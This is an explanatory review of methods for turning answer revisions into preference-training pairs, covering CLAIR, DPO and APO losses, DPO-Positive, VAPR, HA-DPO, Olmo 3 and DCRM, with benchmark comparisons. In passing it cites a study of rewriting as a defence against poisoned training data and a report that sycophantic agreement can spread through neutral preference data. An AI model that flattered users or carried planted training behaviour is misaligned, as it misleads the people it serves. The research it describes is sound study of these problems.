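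Kutasov and colleagues have used these techniques in every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. In smaller trial runs, the improvements from the constitutional documents and high-quality answers lasted through later reinforcement learning. They caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

### Rewriting for readability or to fit what a model knows

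The Chinese company DeepSeek rewrote reasoning to make it easier to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, produced reasoning that was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company prepared thousands of conversational examples of reasoning and fine-tuned a base model on them before any reinforcement learning.

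The fine-tuned model scored much higher than R1-Zero at following instructions (71.7 against 46.6) but lower on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (59.0 against 77.9). The paper attributes the lower mathematics score to the small number of examples. But R1-Zero had already had extensive reinforcement learning and the fine-tuned model hadn't, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the readable style. After its first round of reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model reached 74.0 on AIME and kept its score for following instructions.

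Rewriting a good dataset doesn't necessarily make it worse for training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) tests rewriting as a defence against training data that an attacker has tampered with. To check for side effects, its researchers rewrote LIMA, a set of example answers, in four ways and trained four models on each version. Two of the methods never lowered a model's average performance. A third raised Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score by 8.1 points but lowered at least one model's average performance.

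Training answers can also be rewritten to match what the model can already recall. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes removing claims that the model can't recall, presumably so that it doesn't learn to state things it doesn't know. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B several questions about each claim before training. One answer correctly attributed some lyrics to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but the model named U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so the rewriter replaced the correct answer with a refusal. A larger model that can identify the song would have no reason to learn that refusal, so answers rewritten this way may suit only the model they were made for.

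## Making preference pairs from an original and its revision

A developer who keeps both an original answer and its revision can use them as a preference pair, with the revision preferred and the original rejected. The model then learns from the difference between the two texts as well as from the revision, whereas fine-tuning on revised answers makes no use of the originals.

Most preference pairs are instead made by having a judge pick the better of two separately written answers to the same prompt, from one model or two. These answers differ in many ways unrelated to the judge's choice. The winner may have the right date, but also a friendlier opening, a bulleted list and 200 more words, and the pair doesn't show which of these mattered. If a reviser corrects only the date, that correction is the only difference the model can learn from.

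### The CLAIR recipe

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this idea under the name CLAIR, short for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. It works as follows:

1. The model that the researchers want to train answers a prompt.
2. A stronger model receives the prompt and the answer, and plays a teacher who must "minimally improve a student's answer". It has to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copy the parts that need no correction. It reasons about the changes first, and the new text must not mention that it is a revision.
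3. A program stores the original as the rejected answer and the revision as the preferred one. It discards revisions that break the required format or change the length too much.

No judge checks that the revision is better, so every revision that makes an answer worse produces a mislabeled pair. The method relies on the reviser being clearly stronger than the model it corrects.

In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to the table. The original response gives the number of Paris restaurants as two in one line and three in the next. The revision changes the two to three, but it also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and drops a closing question. A model trained on this pair could learn to pad its answers as well as to count more carefully.

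### What DPO learns from a pair

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It starts from a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, and measures how far training has moved the model from it. For an answer y to a prompt x, the *reward* is

r(y) = β × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference gives to it, and β is a constant, 0.1 in the CLAIR experiments. A positive reward means that training has made the answer more likely, and a negative reward means that it has made the answer less likely. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, then

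DPO loss = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both rewards are 0 at the start, so the loss is 0.693. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two rewards.

The loss depends only on that gap. It can fall because the preferred answer has become more likely, or because both answers have become less likely and the rejected one has fallen further. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed two objectives that specify the direction, which they call anchored preference optimization (APO):

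APO-zero loss = −σ( r(y_w) ) + σ( r(y_l) )

APO-down loss = σ( r(y_w) ) − σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits training data whose preferred answers are better than what the model normally writes. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one's more. It suits a model that already writes better answers than the preferred ones in its training data.

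### The four datasets

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues took 32,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo did the revising and, where needed, the judging.

- CLAIR: Llama's answer, and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it as the preferred answer.
- Judged, same model: two answers from Llama, with GPT-4 Turbo choosing the better.
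- Judged, other models: answers that UltraFeedback already contained, with the judgments it supplied. About 80% of the winners came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- Stronger preferred: Llama's answer, and a new answer that GPT-4 Turbo wrote without seeing it. The new answer always counts as better.

The most important comparison is between CLAIR and the last dataset. The preferred answers in both come from GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison tests whether revising the original matters or whether any GPT-4 Turbo answer would work as well.

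After filtering, each dataset had about 29,000 pairs, except the same-model judged set, which kept 32,000. The researchers trained Llama on each dataset with five objectives: DPO, the two APO objectives, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, and a paired version of KTO, which compares each reward with the model's overall drift from the reference. Every run made 18 passes through the data, and the researchers saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after each pass.

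The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The untrained Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 questions and 40.5% on the August 2024 questions. The table shows how many points the best of the 18 checkpoints gained, with June first and August second.

| Pairs | DPO | KTO | Fine-tuning | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 / 5.05 | 2.15 / 4.65 | 0.65 / 2.70 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
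| Judged, same model | 4.00 / 5.20 | 2.45 / 5.05 | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Judged, other models | 1.10 / 4.30 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.20 / 2.25 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

(The June figures for fine-tuning are doubtful. The paper gives identical results for two of the datasets, and for a third its best checkpoint scores below the average of all 18.)

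CLAIR with APO-zero had the largest gain on both sets of questions. Its gain of 7.65 points on the June questions closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. Fine-tuning on the same revisions without the originals produced a much smaller gain, so including the originals as rejected answers helped in this experiment.

Training with DPO on the stronger model's unrelated answers made the model worse. Even the best checkpoint scored 5 points below the untrained model in June and 3.1 below it in August. Fine-tuning on the same answers without the rejected ones raised the scores by 2.45 and 5.05 points, so the answers themselves weren't the problem. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that training with a contrastive objective lowers the loss through any difference between the two answers, even one unrelated to quality.

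### Why the objective matters

Suppose training reaches one of two states. In the first, the revision has a reward of +0.6 and the original has +0.1. In the second, the revision has −1.0 and the original has −1.5. The gap is 0.5 in both.

| Loss (lower is better) | Rewards +0.6 and +0.1 | Rewards −1.0 and −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| APO-zero | −0.121 | −0.087 |
| APO-down | 0.023 | −0.354 |

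DPO treats the two states as equally good, although in the second the model has become less likely to write the revision than it was before training. With β at 0.1, a reward of −1.0 means the whole answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. Over 300 tokens, each token is only about 3% less likely on average, so the drop can be hard to see in any one word. APO-zero favours the first state, and APO-down strongly favours the second.

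On held-out pairs, DPO first raised the rewards much as APO-zero did, then lowered them for the rest of training, more like APO-down. This fits the June results, where APO-down was the worst objective for CLAIR's pairs and DPO was the second-worst if the doubtful fine-tuning score is left out. Making the revisions less likely is a mistake if they are better than the model's usual answers.

Pairs that share most of their text are particularly prone to this problem. A language model calculates the probability of an answer one token at a time, so if two answers open with the same words, those words contribute equally to both rewards and cancel in the subtraction. DPO therefore does not directly train the model to keep the shared opening likely. Words that the answers share after the first change follow different contexts, so their contributions no longer cancel exactly.

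In 2024, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive for this situation, after finding that DPO was especially likely to lower the probability of the preferred answer when the two answers differed by only a few edits. It adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was at the start:

DPO-Positive loss = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) − λ × max(0, −r(y_w)) )

In the first state above, the preferred answer's reward is positive, so the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.474. In the second, with λ set to 1, the loss rises to 0.974. Unlike APO-zero, DPO-Positive keeps the ordinary DPO loss as long as the preferred answer is at least as probable as it is under the reference model, so it is a smaller change for someone who already uses DPO.

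### How well the CLAIR result holds up

The 7.65-point gain comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the same questions used to measure the gain, so some of it must be luck. The average checkpoint in that run gained 2.93 points, and with 988 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

On the August questions, CLAIR's lead over the best result for same-model judged pairs shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6. Averaged over all checkpoints, however, CLAIR with its best objective led the judged pairs with their best objective by 1.33 points on both sets of questions. An appendix tests objectives that treat each answer separately instead of in pairs, and one of these brought the average for judged pairs on the August questions to 3.92, against 4.39 for CLAIR. These results make a small advantage for CLAIR plausible, but not one of three points.

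The poor result with DPO didn't repeat either. Training on CLAIR's pairs with DPO gained only 0.55 points on the June questions but 5.05 on the August questions. The theory about falling rewards may still be right, but it doesn't explain why the same training run gained almost nothing on one set and did almost as well as APO-zero on the other. With DPO, same-model judged pairs did better than CLAIR's pairs on both sets, so these results give someone who plans to use plain DPO little reason to switch to revisions.

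More than half of the June gain came from 267 trivia questions, on which accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on the 231 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Judged pairs of answers that Llama had written itself also raised the trivia score, to 42.4%, so at least part of the improvement is probably in how the model uses or states what it already knows.

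The judged pairs did better on AlpacaEval, a second test that uses a model to judge answers and corrects for their length. Their best gain was 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give this test less weight because its judge has no correct answers to refer to, and because the length correction may fail for a model that always writes long answers. Both objections are reasonable, but the researchers also say that AlpacaEval closely matches human rankings of models.

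The revisions were also far from minimal. They differed from the originals by an average of 1,108 character edits, only 12% fewer than the 1,258 between two separate answers from Llama. Answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch differed by 1,607. The two texts in a pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens in CLAIR's pairs and 39% in the same-model judged pairs. The experiment therefore compares pairs of moderately different texts with pairs of slightly more different ones. It doesn't show what would happen if the reviser changed only what was wrong.

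Training on CLAIR pairs also made the model's AlpacaEval answers longer, by 520 characters with APO-zero and by 966 with DPO. The instruction to be more engaging may have encouraged the reviser to add material, as it did in the restaurant example. Requiring the reviser to keep to the original's length would remove the length difference from the pairs.

### Chains of revisions

CLAIR revises each answer once and treats the revision as better. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds a check and repeats the process. A model criticises an answer, rewrites it, and compares the new version with the old one. If it judges the new version better, it revises again, up to ten times; otherwise it keeps the old version and stops. This produces a chain of answers, each judged better than the one before. The researchers built chains for more than 78,000 prompts, using Llama 3.3 70B as both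 reviser and judge.

A chain of four answers contains six possible preference pairs, but they aren't equally reliable. When the judge compared neighbouring answers again in shuffled order, it always preferred the first revision to the original. Agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within the first four revisions. At the end of a chain, when choosing between the last accepted answer and the rejected attempt to improve it, its choices were close to random. Pairing the original with the final answer is therefore more reliable than pairing the last two versions, but it produces more unrelated differences because each round can change the style a little more.

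Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned models only on the last answer in each chain, not on these pairs, so their results don't directly measure the value of the preferences. The table compares fine-tuning on the original answers in TÜLU, a large public dataset, with fine-tuning on the revised ones.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Original answers | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 70.5 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
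| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AlpacaEval | 85.1 | 88.2 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

The revised answers helped, but by less than stated in the paper's summary. The 19% improvement on MT-Bench given there matches the small model's rise from 6.3 to 7.5, which includes the benefit of the original dataset. Compared with training on the original answers, the improvement is about 9%. In the summary, judges preferred the new models in over 74% of comparisons, but in the detailed results the figure ranges from 61.6% to 72.1%. Part of the small model's gain may come from learning to imitate a much larger model.

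Using a judge to check revisions seems worthwhile. GPT-4 rated the results better than those of the same procedure without a judge in up to 72.5% of cases. The advantage was largest after many rounds, when revision without a judge had continued after it stopped being useful.

### Pairs from human edits

Meta also used human revisions for the Llama 3.1 models. According to its 2024 report on the Llama 3 family, annotators chose the better of two answers and could then improve it, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers: edited, chosen and rejected.

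The edited and chosen answers form a revision pair. The edited and rejected answers form a pair with a larger gap in quality but less shared text. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say Meta's process apparently aims to widen the quality gap rather than keep the two texts close. Human edits avoid the habits of a model reviser but cost much more.

### Making the rejected answer on purpose

A developer who has good answers can make pairs in the opposite direction, by damaging each answer and using the damaged version as the rejected one. PURR used the same method to train an editor, and *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models that answer questions about images.

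The researchers started with questions, images and correct answers from a public training set, and sorted the questions into ten types, such as counting, colour and position. For each type, they instructed GPT-4o to introduce a relevant error into the correct answer while keeping its length and style. If the correct answer is that four planes are visible, the rejected answer might be that six are. GPT-4o edited the text without interpreting the image, which the researchers consider more reliable. For some types, they also kept a list of substitutions GPT-4o had overused, to keep the errors varied.

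This produced 30,000 pairs that are much closer to the ideal than CLAIR's. The two answers in a pair differ by 6 word edits on average, compared with 30 to 97 in four earlier datasets for such models. Annotators checked 500 pairs, and 97% met the researchers' requirements for a good rejected answer.

Training with DPO on these pairs improved the average score across ten tests by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. The newest family gained least, perhaps because it made fewer of the mistakes in the pairs. The models also became less inclined to answer "yes" to every yes/no question, a common fault in LLaVA. Using the open model Qwen3-32B to introduce the errors gave 99% of the performance of using GPT-4o, so the method doesn't need an expensive editor.

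These results weaken the idea that DPO can't work on pairs of nearly identical answers. They don't rule out the drop in the preferred answer's probability that DPO-Positive guards against, since a model can improve on a test even as that probability falls.

The main disadvantage is that the rejected answers contain planted errors rather than the model's own. A model that never miscounts planes learns little from a pair in which the rejected answer miscounts them. CLAIR's originals, by contrast, come from the model being trained. In its experiment, judged pairs of that model's own answers also worked better than judged pairs of other models' answers.

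### Pairs from corrected hallucinations

Preference pairs can also come from correcting a model's own hallucinations. HA-DPO, a method from 2023, uses GPT-4 to correct false statements in a model's descriptions of images and treats the corrected descriptions as the preferred answers. It then rewrites both versions in a matching style, because the corrections would otherwise sound like GPT-4.

In the comparison by Wadhawan and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.8 on open-ended questions after HA-DPO training, up from 64.8. Its score fell from 85.9 to 83.5 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. The drop is disappointing because HA-DPO is meant to reduce hallucination, but one test of one model isn't conclusive. The two answers in HA-DPO's pairs differed by an average of 49 word edits, so matching their styles still left many other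 differences possible.

The same approach could turn the output of a fact-correcting editor such as RARR or FACTCORRECTOR into training data for text models. Each preference pair is useful only if the correction is right, and FACTCORRECTOR often removed true claims as well as false ones. The correction should also be a fact that the model can recall but sometimes gets wrong. Otherwise, the model may learn to make claims it has no basis for, as can happen with fine-tuning.

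### Small differences or large gaps

CLAIR aims to keep irrelevant differences between the two answers small. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, focuses instead on making the difference in quality large. For each prompt, it pairs a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B with a rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Neither answer is a revision of the other, and no judge compares them.

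*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that training on pairs of weak answers can improve a model if one answer in each pair is better than the other. In its best dataset of such pairs, the preferred answers came from a model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 1.5 billion. The researchers read the pairs and found no single respect in which the preferred answers were always better, so useful pairs evidently don't need to isolate one improvement.

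Training on Qwen3 32B's answers raised Olmo 3's average score only when they were paired with rejected answers. An early version of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, and every score fell. Training with DPO on the same answers, with a much smaller model's answers as the rejected ones, raised the average to 72.9, though the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

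For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the developers first tried to improve their older judged data by using newer models to write the answers and a better judge to rank them. This brought no improvement, probably because all the answers were now good and the judge was choosing between answers of similar quality, so they then made the rejected answers worse.

| Preference data | Average score |
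|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older judged pairs | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs from newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

Lightly revising an answer that was already good produces two good answers, much like the judged pairs that failed to help, so such a pair may not help either. Selecting pairs with a large difference in quality can also reduce the training needed. On reasoning problems, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that DPO improved a model with as few as 1,000 pairs selected this way from about 16,500.

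Olmo 3 succeeded with separately written answers, whereas preferring a stronger model's separate answer did harm in the CLAIR experiment. The difference may lie in what each model learned to avoid. In the CLAIR experiment, the rejected answers were the trained model's own, so DPO pushed it away from its normal way of writing. In Olmo 3, they came from a model that averaged 35.1 on the tests, far below the model in training, which loses little by moving away from such answers. The two Qwen3 models that wrote Olmo 3's pairs also belong to one family and may write more alike than Llama and GPT-4 Turbo do. Neither experiment tests these explanations.

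### Weighing the gap against the distance

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combined the two aims in one number. They divide the difference in quality between two answers by how different the texts are:

DCRM = ( σ(R) − 0.5 ) / ( E + P + 1 )

R is the difference between the scores that a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) gives the preferred and rejected answers. E is the number of token edits between the two answers. P is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the untrained model.

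Suppose two separate answers have R = 0.04, E = 400 and P = 100. Their DCRM is about 0.00002. A revision pair with half the quality gap (R = 0.02), but E = 100 and P = 50, has a DCRM of about 0.000033. By this measure the revision pair is better, because a larger share of the difference between its texts is improvement. If the revision improved nothing, R and the DCRM would both be 0, however close the texts were.

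Across datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with how much training improved a model on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the quality gap alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone. This supports taking both into account, but DCRM still leaves much of the variation in improvement unexplained.

Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to choose pairs from a pool of Llama 2's own answers. Before training, the model won 12.57% of AlpacaEval's comparisons. Training on the pairs with the highest DCRM raised this to 22.41%, about the same as training on the pairs with the largest gap in quality (22.36%). When they ignored quality and chose the pairs with the closest texts, it reached only 14.81%. DCRM helped more when the answers came from other models, whose texts differed more. Closeness therefore seems to help remove noise once there is a real gap in quality, but it can't replace that gap.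 The main experiments didn't include revision pairs, so it is a guess that DCRM would rank those correctly.

### The reviser's habits

Edit distance counts all differences alike, but a difference does more damage if it always falls on the same side. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show this with a simple formula. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as a bulleted list. If it appears in a share p_w of the preferred answers and p_l of the rejected ones, then someone who looks only at that feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

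accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × | p_w − p_l |

If the strong model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 30%, guessing which model wrote an answer from whether it contains a list is 75% accurate. DPO can then lower its loss a lot by teaching the model to write lists. More data of the same kind won't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. When many models supply the answers and a judge ranks them, each model's habits appear in both preferred and rejected answers and partly cancel out.

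Curci and colleagues trained a small Olmo 2 model on pairs from several combinations of a strong and a weak model, including the two Qwen3 models that Olmo 3 used. Its average score on four tests fell by 0.14 points, whereas training on judged answers from many models to the same prompts raised it by 4.80. Judged answers from many models also did better with six other small models. Using answers from more models without a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained.

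These results conflict with Olmo 3's, where pairs from two fixed models did slightly better than the best judged pairs. Olmo 3's developers limited the length difference to 100 tokens for conversational prompts, which removes one obvious cue, and they tried several dataset sizes and kept the best. Their highest score came from mixing the two kinds of pair, which both studies support. Some habits may be harder to filter out than length. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can pass into a model through preference data on neutral subjects.

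The formula also applies to revisions, since it depends only on how often a feature appears in the preferred and rejected answers. Lists don't help identify the preferred answer if the reviser copies the original's lists and adds none. But if the reviser adds a list to 10% of answers and never removes one, guessing from lists alone picks the preferred answer 55% of the time. Revisions therefore have an advantage over separately written answers only if the reviser leaves the style alone. CLAIR used one reviser for every pair, and its models wrote longer answers after training, which suggests that they learned some of that reviser's habits. Using several revisers, or telling the reviser to keep the original's length and format, would be an easy precaution.

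If a strong reviser rewrote a weak model's poor answer, the two versions might differ greatly in quality but still share most of their text. None of these experiments tried that. It might not work, because a very poor answer may need so many changes that little of the original survives.
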